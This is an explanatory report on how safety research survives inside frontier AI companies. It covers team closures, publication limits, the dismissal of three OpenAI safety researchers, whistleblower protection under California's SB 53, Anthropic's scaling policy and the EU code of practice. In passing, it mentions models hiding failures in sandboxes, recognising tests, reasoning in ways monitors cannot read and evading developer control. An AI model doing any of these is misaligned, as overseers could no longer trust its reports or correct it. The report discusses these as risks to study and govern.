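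A company can get much of the benefit of both structures if safety specialists work inside the model teams but a central head of safety decides their pay, promotion and long-term assignments. The head would also need enough staff of her own to run independent checks. OpenAI's arrangement could work like this if Jain controls the time and careers of the research leaders who report to her. If someone else sets their daily priorities and she mostly receives updates, OpenAI's embedded safety staff have little central protection.

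### What survives a closure

**People** often stay at the company after their team is closed. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, it folded the group into its broader research (Fortune, 2024). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that some former members could continue similar projects in other teams. Yet many of their colleagues left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the number of people working on the safety of future AGI systems fell within a few months from about 30 to about 16 in August 2024. This is one person's estimate, and some of those who left may have done so for unrelated reasons.

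Employees who are transferred can also keep their jobs but lose their projects. Rosie Campbell had studied dangerous capabilities, possible sentience in AI systems and the control of AI agents. She left OpenAI after AGI Readiness closed and told colleagues that she couldn't see a place to continue that kind of work there. Unusual research needs a manager willing to defend it, and most teams that take in extra staff already have full agendas.

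**Code** belongs to the company, so a departing researcher normally has to leave it behind. The coding test would still be in OpenAI's or Anthropic's files if its author went to a rival, but to use it, a new owner would need to know why she chose each test case, which results were false alarms, and what to change for the next model. Spending a few days writing instructions before a closure can save the new owner months of work.

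Published methods don't depend on any one employer. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors who had worked at OpenAI at the time were still there in October 2024, though the count may include some people twice. Anyone could still read and build on the papers. Publication is less useful for a method that relies on private training records or an unreleased model, because outsiders can understand the method but can't repeat the experiment.

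Access rights usually come with a particular job. If a researcher moves to a product team, security staff have good reason to withdraw her access to models in training, even if she hasn't finished her study. A company can grant access again on other terms. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, compute credits and early access to models for his independent work. He hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence or make people doubt it. Such an offer can keep research going, but the company can later refuse to renew it.

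Unfinished studies are particularly easy to lose because they have no results to persuade a new manager to continue them. Brundage tried to prevent this by arranging for some projects to move to Mission Alignment. That team closed about 16 months later, so any still under way needed a third team. There is no public record of how many found one. Before a team closes, its head could list every unfinished study with its new owner, its remaining compute and a date for deciding whether to continue. Executives might still cancel some, but they would have to do so openly.

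Promises are fragile when they depend on one leader or team. If an executive promises a researcher compute for four years and has a 30% chance of leaving or changing jobs in any year, the chance that the executive is still in place at the end is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If two executives make the promise and their departures or job changes are independent, the chance that at least one remains is about 42%. In practice it is probably lower, since leaders often leave together, as Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike did.

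The people who remain may not know what the company has promised. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was divided among separate groups, and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised". When staff don't know about a promise, a new head can't act on it and junior researchers can't hold her to it.

A written policy is more durable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, stayed in place after both Mądry and Candela stopped leading the team. But executives can rewrite a policy too. When OpenAI published a second version in April 2025, former employee Steven Adler welcomed the update but criticised the company for dropping a promise to test versions of its models with extra training in dangerous subjects, such as bioengineering. The tests were meant to find out how much help a determined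 user could get from the models.

Superalignment's central idea survived at a competitor. Anthropic hired Leike in May 2024 to lead a new team, according to Improve the News' *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team* (2024). Goldman reported that Jan Hendrik Kirchner had also left OpenAI, and he later co-wrote Anthropic's study of agents that look for ways to correct bad behaviour in models. In 2023, OpenAI had planned a much more ambitious version of these agents, an automated alignment researcher.

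Anthropic published its first results in April 2026, almost two years after Superalignment closed. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the agents needed more capable models than existed in 2024. The researchers could take their experience and published ideas with them, but not the 20% of compute that OpenAI had promised, so they had to find new compute, colleagues and a sponsor.

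## Permission to publish, and what employees do when they are overruled

OpenAI published its plan for an automated alignment researcher in 2023, which helped Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner when they moved to Anthropic. If OpenAI had kept the plan secret, the two researchers might have had to worry about taking a trade secret to a competitor.

The researcher with the coding test has the same reason to publish a paper, but her employer can refuse permission. If it does, she can accept the decision, argue against it, take the matter outside the company or leave. A colleague whose safety warning executives have rejected has much the same choices.

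### What a paper does for a project

Publication gives a researcher credit that other employers recognise. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak co-led a paper about chain-of-thought monitoring, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and both men later joined OpenAI. A well-known paper also helps a manager recruit, because candidates already know what the project is about.

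Outsiders can check published work. If the researcher releases part of her test, people at other companies can run it on their own models and tell her which hidden failures it misses. She would still keep some test cases secret from outsiders, as she would from her own company's training team.

A paper also makes it more awkward to close a project quietly. In October 2026, OpenAI's research leaders defended their record on *monitorability*, or how easily people can follow what a model is thinking, by pointing to their publications and a set of tests they had released openly. Financial Express reproduced their statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Dropping that research soon afterwards would be embarrassing. But publication is only modest protection. Superalignment published experiments in December 2023, and OpenAI closed the team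 five months later.

### Why companies hold research back

A company has good reasons to check a paper before release. A detailed account of a jailbreak helps attackers until someone fixes the weakness, and the results of expensive experiments help rivals. A careless sentence about a model's dangers may also be quoted in a lawsuit, which matters more once a company has public shareholders.

Secrecy and safety conflict most directly over a model's architecture, or basic design. In the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Outsiders need to know something about such a model's design to judge how hard it would be to monitor, but the design is also what a rival would most like to know.

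Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki called the report "confused", but also worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor.

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules as competition grew. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One employee said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look hostile. A person close to Google DeepMind said it doesn't block papers on security flaws and gives the affected company time to fix them before publication. Six months can be long enough for a newer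 model to replace the one tested in a study like the coding test.

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's publication rules comes from people who found them too strict. When Miles Brundage left in 2024, he wrote that he had helped draft several versions of the publication policy. He thought some limits were reasonable in a company, but OpenAI's had become too much for him. The economist Tom Cunningham complained that OpenAI discouraged research critical of AI's effects. His complaint is more troubling, because a study of job losses rarely contains anything an attacker or a rival could use.

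Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it shares safety research but generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. In October 2026 it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems. It told employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures. This rule covers only one evaluator and doesn't apply to papers, but it makes fairly clear what employees may say and to whom.

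A researcher whose paper is under review mainly needs a deadline, a written reason if the answer is no, and someone to appeal to. Public accounts of the three companies contain little information about any of these.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

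Balesni had spent part of the summer arguing that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt his own proposal, which contained no company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

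After The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

The three fired researchers say they never received a written explanation, and each recalls being told a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year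 earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

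OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the secret it wants to protect. But it could have told the three in writing what they had done wrong, and they say it didn't. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI punished a leak, punished dissent or applied an unclear rule to contacts it had encouraged.

On 8 October the three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to host outside auditors, preserve monitorability and protect open discussion, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI agreed that monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Later that month it disclosed a pilot with METR and Redwood, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings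 METR could share.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November.

Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants clear rules for contact with auditors. Until a company has such rules, a researcher who wants outside comments on her test should ask for written permission that names the recipient, the material and the messaging app. She may not be able to prove a manager's spoken approval after the manager leaves.

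### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson's departure became public in the same week, but he chose to leave, and no public evidence connects him with the leak investigation. He had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with major launches, including 12 for frontier models, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it hurried from launch to launch. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and argued that before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work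 with outside evaluators, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

Robinson was in a good position to see how much time OpenAI left for safety work before a launch. But his main charge is about culture, which is harder to check than a claim that the company skipped a particular test. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone.

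### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of these choices. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (*exit*) or complain and try to change it (*voice*). *Loyalty* makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Voice is also more effective when managers believe that the person complaining might leave.

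Hirschman noticed that members can't fully exit an organisation whose output affects everyone. A researcher who leaves OpenAI still lives with whatever risks its models create, unlike a customer who escapes a bad product by changing brands. Some members of such organisations therefore leave and keep complaining from outside.

**Internal appeal** is the least risky option for an employee, but executives can easily ignore it. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees say no extra security measures followed. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report republished by DT Next, describes the exchange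 and mentions no punishment of either employee. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company has internal channels for reporting safety issues and takes concerns seriously.

OpenAI extended its monitoring only after the attack. But the warnings were in writing, so journalists could later read what executives had been told. Members of Congress then pointed out that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to one of their earlier letters.

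**Collective letters** spread the risk among many people. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter, asked the US government to help slow AI development if necessary. Wang later counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they were 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. A company can't easily punish a tenth of its staff. Wang lost her job, but there is no public evidence that her signature was the reason.

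In September Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing. By then METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher alarmed by it, had resigned and publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity. The letter probably made it easier for the two chief executives to agree, but the report and the resignation were closer in time to their change of position.

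The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit terms involved both a public statement and a report to a regulator. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up his equity to remain free to criticise OpenAI. He later estimated that this equity was worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the Vox report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released former employees from the promise.

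In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting problems to the authorities. The whistleblowers stayed anonymous, which lowered their risk of retaliation but made their claims harder for outsiders to judge. The clearest change had come earlier, in May, when the terms became public.

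An employee who **resigns** loses her salary, her access to models and usually her project. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, and his letter about the pressures on staff gave few details. Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher, left OpenAI the same week. She wrote in The New York Times that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT because people had told the chatbot intimate things that advertisers could exploit, and she suggested other ways to pay for the service.

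OpenAI went ahead with its advertising tests, and Anthropic announced no change in response to Sharma's letter. Hitzig's essay was nevertheless more useful to outsiders than the letter, because they can compare OpenAI's advertising practices with the dangers she described.

### What California's law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given some employees of frontier developers more protection when they report serious risks. Its strongest provisions apply to a "covered employee", which the text on FindLaw defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, according to a California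 Assembly committee analysis, although companies often hire contractors to test models.

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety if it stems from a catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that does one of the following:

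- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She may also report violations of the law's rules for companies, which older California law lets any employee do.

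Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the company must update the person who made a report each month on its investigation and any action it has taken. Officers and directors must receive the reports and responses at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. Such a channel could have helped at OpenAI after Altman's removal and return in 2023, when the investigation reportedly gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew.

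An anonymous report may still reveal its author. If only three people know about the coding test, the company can infer that one of them reported it, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop the company from trying to find out which one. A covered employee may use the internal channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. If a company identifies and punishes someone who was honest but had weak evidence, she may have no claim under this part of SB 53.

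A refused budget or a cancelled project doesn't qualify by itself, but it may if it leaves a danger in place or breaks a rule, as these versions of the researcher's situation show.

| What happens | Does SB 53 protect a report about it? |
|---|---|
| Executives refuse compute for the coding test | No, unless she can point to a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law |
| The company cancels the test although its published safety framework requires it | Probably, for any employee at a large developer, because the company may be violating its own framework |
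| The company says it tests every model for hidden failures but has stopped | Probably, if the statement concerns catastrophic risk and is materially misleading, but not if it was made in good faith and was reasonable |
| The test shows that a model hides failures in a sandbox | Only if she has reasonable cause to believe the result reveals a catastrophic danger |
| She gives the result to a journalist | The law does not explicitly protect public disclosure |

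The anonymous channel may still help an employee whose project is cancelled. If she believes in good faith that the danger she was studying is catastrophic, she can report the danger and mention that the company has stopped examining it. Directors would then learn of a decision they would never hear about through the ordinary ranking of projects, but this provision would not require them to restore her compute.

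An employee who claims retaliation must first show that her protected report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons. Courts can order temporary relief and award legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is too small to matter much to a company that earns billions, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more.

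The law would not clearly have protected the three OpenAI researchers' contacts with METR or Greenblatt, because neither is on its list of recipients. It might protect their warnings to OpenAI's leaders about monitorability, if the researchers had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information. A court could examine evidence that neither side has made public.

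### Do departures weaken the people who stay?

Hirschman warned that the people who care most about quality often leave first, though they would have complained most effectively had they stayed. Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, including two whom the company had reportedly fired. Only three of the ten researchers and other main contributors to a post about Superalignment's grants five months earlier were still at the company. These departures left junior researchers with fewer potential sponsors that summer.

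The reply is that people who can leave have more influence while they stay. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, when about 95% of them signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He was back within days. Several of the employees most worried about safety, including Leike and Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed. So the same kind of threat can work against safety advocates when most of their colleagues disagree with them.

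A threat to leave persuades a company only if it expects to lose more from the departures than from giving in. Suppose executives rate the harm from a delay at 6 points and the harm from losing five safety researchers at 10. If they think there is a 50% chance that the researchers will leave, the expected loss is 5 points and they refuse. At 70%, it is 7 points and they agree to the delay. The threat has no force if executives would be glad to see their critics leave.

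Employees who stay in order to have influence risk having their objections ignored. Hirschman described officials in the Johnson administration who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to expect the objections, listened politely and carried on. A safety researcher who protests before every launch and then helps with it may end up in the same position.

The objection seems stronger than the reply when one person leaves alone, but weaker when a group leaves and the company needs their skills soon. Anthropic's safety staff gained some bargaining power of this kind in November 2026, when the company made its next training run depend on safety progress. The researcher with the coding test has much less. If she threatens to resign over a few weeks of compute, executives will probably let her go, but they might reconsider if the two colleagues who know the training code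 said they would leave with her.

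## Which commitments, boards and laws protect safety work

A researcher whose threat to resign carries no weight can look for something stronger to rely on, such as a published policy, a board with authority over safety, or a law. Four questions help to show how much protection each one gives her:

- Does it name a resource, such as compute, staff or money?
- Who can check whether the company complies?
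- What happens if the company doesn't comply?
- Can the people it binds change it?

OpenAI's 20% pledge specified a resource, but outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, breaking it carried no penalty, and OpenAI later decided what counted towards it.

### How a safety framework creates demand for research

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early policies, which provide for tests during training and before and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting work if the safeguards are too weak. A company that adopts such a policy needs researchers to design the tests and engineers to build the safeguards, so they don't have to argue for their work from scratch. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September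 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be strict about when work had to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. An executive who wanted the next model therefore had a reason to fund the safeguards it would need. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the policy with driving Anthropic's work on classifiers that block dangerous content.

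A requirement also affects which research people do. The first version of the policy made Anthropic test its models every three months. The company later found that this led teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. If the coding test had to run on a tight schedule, its author might spend her time rerunning it instead of fixing its weaknesses.

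The same revision removed Anthropic's earlier mention of using 1% of compute for *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full abilities in a test. Anthropic instead asked testers to match the effort they would expect from an attacker. If the 1% referred to training compute, a training run of 5 million chip-hours would have provided 50,000 for elicitation, more than the 32,256 the coding test needed in the earlier example. Matching an attacker's effort might take more compute than that, but an auditor can check a percentage much more easily.

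### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen.

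Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it was better, on balance, for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. GovAI has a point, because a false promise would have misled researchers too. But the old pledge gave safety staff some leverage even if Anthropic might eventually have broken it, because no executive could count on that happening.

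The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their protections.

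"Highly capable" means that either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. At double the pace, two years of normal progress happen in one. If effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would then grow 81-fold.

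Just before the IPO, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary. This is weak evidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for highly capable models. If it has, the commitments to delay could start to matter.

Anthropic can also delay training when the policy doesn't require it. Amodei presented the postponement announced in November as a precaution. This suggests the company will sometimes do more than it has promised, but researchers can't enforce a voluntary delay if executives change their minds.

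### Public goals and risk reports

Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic wants the roadmap to be a "forcing function for work that would otherwise be challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource". Employee-started projects need something close to this, but the goals are not binding. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows what happened to the goals the company has completed or withdrawn.

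| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Find more weaknesses in the filters than the outside bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Completed in October 2026 |
| Build prototypes of extreme security measures | 15 May and 30 September 2026 | Postponed in part, then broadly completed in September |
| Report on how keeping customer data could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
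| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, which sets out the principles Anthropic wants its model to follow | 1 October 2026 | Mostly met, then retired |

The bug-bounty goal shows how a target can support research. Anthropic set it in February with only moderate confidence of success. The company had a technical approach in mind but warned that research progress was hard to predict. By October an automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of filters. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic might have done this work without the goal, but the goal gave the people doing it a public deadline to cite when they asked for resources.

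However, a project on the roadmap can still lose those resources. In May, Anthropic postponed part of its work on extreme security measures to free staff and other resources for more basic security improvements. It explained the decision publicly, and it may have been right about which work would do more for safety.

After completing the report on customer data, Anthropic decided it didn't need another goal with a deadline because other internal processes would provide enough pressure. It later changed its data retention policy, then reversed part of the change after customers complained. A public goal might not have prevented the reversal, but the policy governing such goals would have required Anthropic to discuss missing it in the next risk report.

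The retired goal concerned alignment, as does the coding test. Anthropic had checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. It also admitted that it had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than planned. In the roadmap's October update, Anthropic (2026) listed five current goals, on security, misuse, internal monitoring and government policy, and none specifically for alignment. The researcher with the coding test therefore had no alignment goal to cite, though she could offer her test as part of the internal monitoring.

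Risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, might help her more. Each report must explain why the company believes its models' risks are justified. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The company needs evidence for such claims, and the coding test could support or weaken them.

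Once Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it has to follow that description or report noteworthy changes. If the coding test became part of such a safeguard, executives could still drop it, but they would have to disclose the change if it was noteworthy. This is probably the best protection the policy offers her.

The policy mentions resources mainly in the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". It sets no minimum. The officer also approves development and deployment decisions with the chief executive, so the same person helps decide whether a model may proceed and judges whether safety work has enough staff and compute.

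Anthropic's employees can check some of this. At least 200 of them receive the full risk report, and all staff with ordinary clearance get a version with few redactions. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. The company must investigate reported breaches, correct any it confirms and update the board every quarter.

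The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. At least one revision added a check on executives. According to Anthropic's log of changes (2026), version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

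### OpenAI's safety cases

Safety cases are structured arguments about risk that can support several kinds of decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses them as arguments for deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for both development and deployment decisions. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require safety cases, or similar documentation, while frontier models are being trained.

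A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Suppose the main claim is that a training run can continue at acceptable risk. One smaller claim might be that monitors will notice if the model deceives its developers, which would depend partly on the model reporting its failures honestly. A good result on the coding test would be evidence for that smaller claim. If the test showed the model hiding failures, the developer would have to add a safeguard, find other evidence or stop the run.

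This could quickly turn an employee's side project into required work. It could also reduce the researcher to supplying favourable evidence, because the people writing the case want training to continue. To prevent this, someone with no stake in the training run should be able to reject the case and ask for more tests.

By November OpenAI had listed safety cases among its own processes, but no law required them or penalised a company for approving a weak one. The proposal also doesn't reserve compute for producing the evidence. If a team has only enough chips for the tests the current argument relies on, a study that might challenge that argument could still go without compute.

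### What OpenAI's committee can order

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops and deploys its models and require extra protections. Delaware's attorney general included these powers in the published conditions for not opposing OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring.

The published conditions don't give the committee a budget or authority to assign staff or compute. But the power to halt a release can force executives to provide resources. If the committee required the coding test before a launch, executives would have to find the chips or delay the launch. The committee can use this power only against dangers it knows about. According to the comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to company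 leaders and the committee. Much of what the committee knows therefore comes from inside the company, and the group can't pass on findings from a study that never started.

OpenAI can't easily remove these powers on its own, because they were among the state's terms for allowing the restructuring. The committee can still choose to use them rarely, and outsiders mostly see the releases it allows rather than the questions it asks beforehand.

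### Anthropic's trust after the flotation

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors. It holds one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board's directors, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which is based on the prospectus. The share has no economic value to the trustees and generally carries no vote on other shareholder matters. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly.

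Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through another special share, and the public shareholders have the rest. The trust doesn't manage daily operations, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out. It therefore can't order Anthropic to give a safety team 10% of its compute. It could elect directors who want the team to have that compute, and the board could then instruct the chief executive to provide it.

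Even that route may be harder than it looks. The trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. If the founders' three directors opposed a compute order, the trust would need the seventh vote to win four to three. Mowshowitz (2026) also concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

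The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the trust elected both directors before the flotation. This links the trust more closely to safety oversight than its distance from daily business suggests.

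The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust a more direct power. Executives may argue that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already just as dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. The trust can therefore demand better evidence before it agrees, but the board only has to consult the trust to change the rule.

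Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. That description fits a trustee Anthropic recently announced, Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. A former central banker may be very good at resisting pressure from powerful companies, but would need advice on whether a test for hidden failures is worth three weeks of compute. The trust agreement isn't public, according to loops, so outsiders can't fully check what the trustees may do or how they can be removed.

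### The European Union's rule on resources

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Under Measure 8.2 of its safety and security chapter, a company's governing bodies must oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people who manage these risks. These resources include "human resources", "financial resources", "access to information and knowledge" and "computational resources".

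The measure covers most of what the researcher needs, and it is the only current rule discussed here that explicitly requires companies to give safety staff compute. But it protects people the company has made responsible for a systemic risk. A researcher with an unofficial idea benefits only if she or her manager has such a job.

The "appropriate" standard is also hard to enforce. If two similar companies each have 100 units of compute, and one gives its risk staff 2 while the other gives them 10, both could call their allocation appropriate. An inspector could verify who was responsible for each risk, what they received and whether directors had discussed it. The most useful evidence would be a written request from the responsible team explaining why it couldn't assess a risk without more compute, together with the refusal.

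The European Commission enforces the Act and, since August 2026, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion. A company that stops following the code has to show another way that it complies with the Act, though breaking the code is not an offence in itself.

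### Which framework does California enforce?

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices to ensure implementation" and how the company assesses risks from using its models internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

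The law doesn't require a particular level of staff, money or compute. The state attorney general could check that the framework exists and that the company ran the tests described in it and explained any material changes. If the framework promised the coding test, records would show whether engineers had run it, but a violation would be much harder to prove if the framework promised only "adequate" testing.

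California may not be able to make Anthropic keep a commitment that appears only in its best-known safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, although the company still can't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic writes in the policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". According to Mowshowitz, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic's compliance framework as weaker than the policy and lacking binding provisions on internal deployment.

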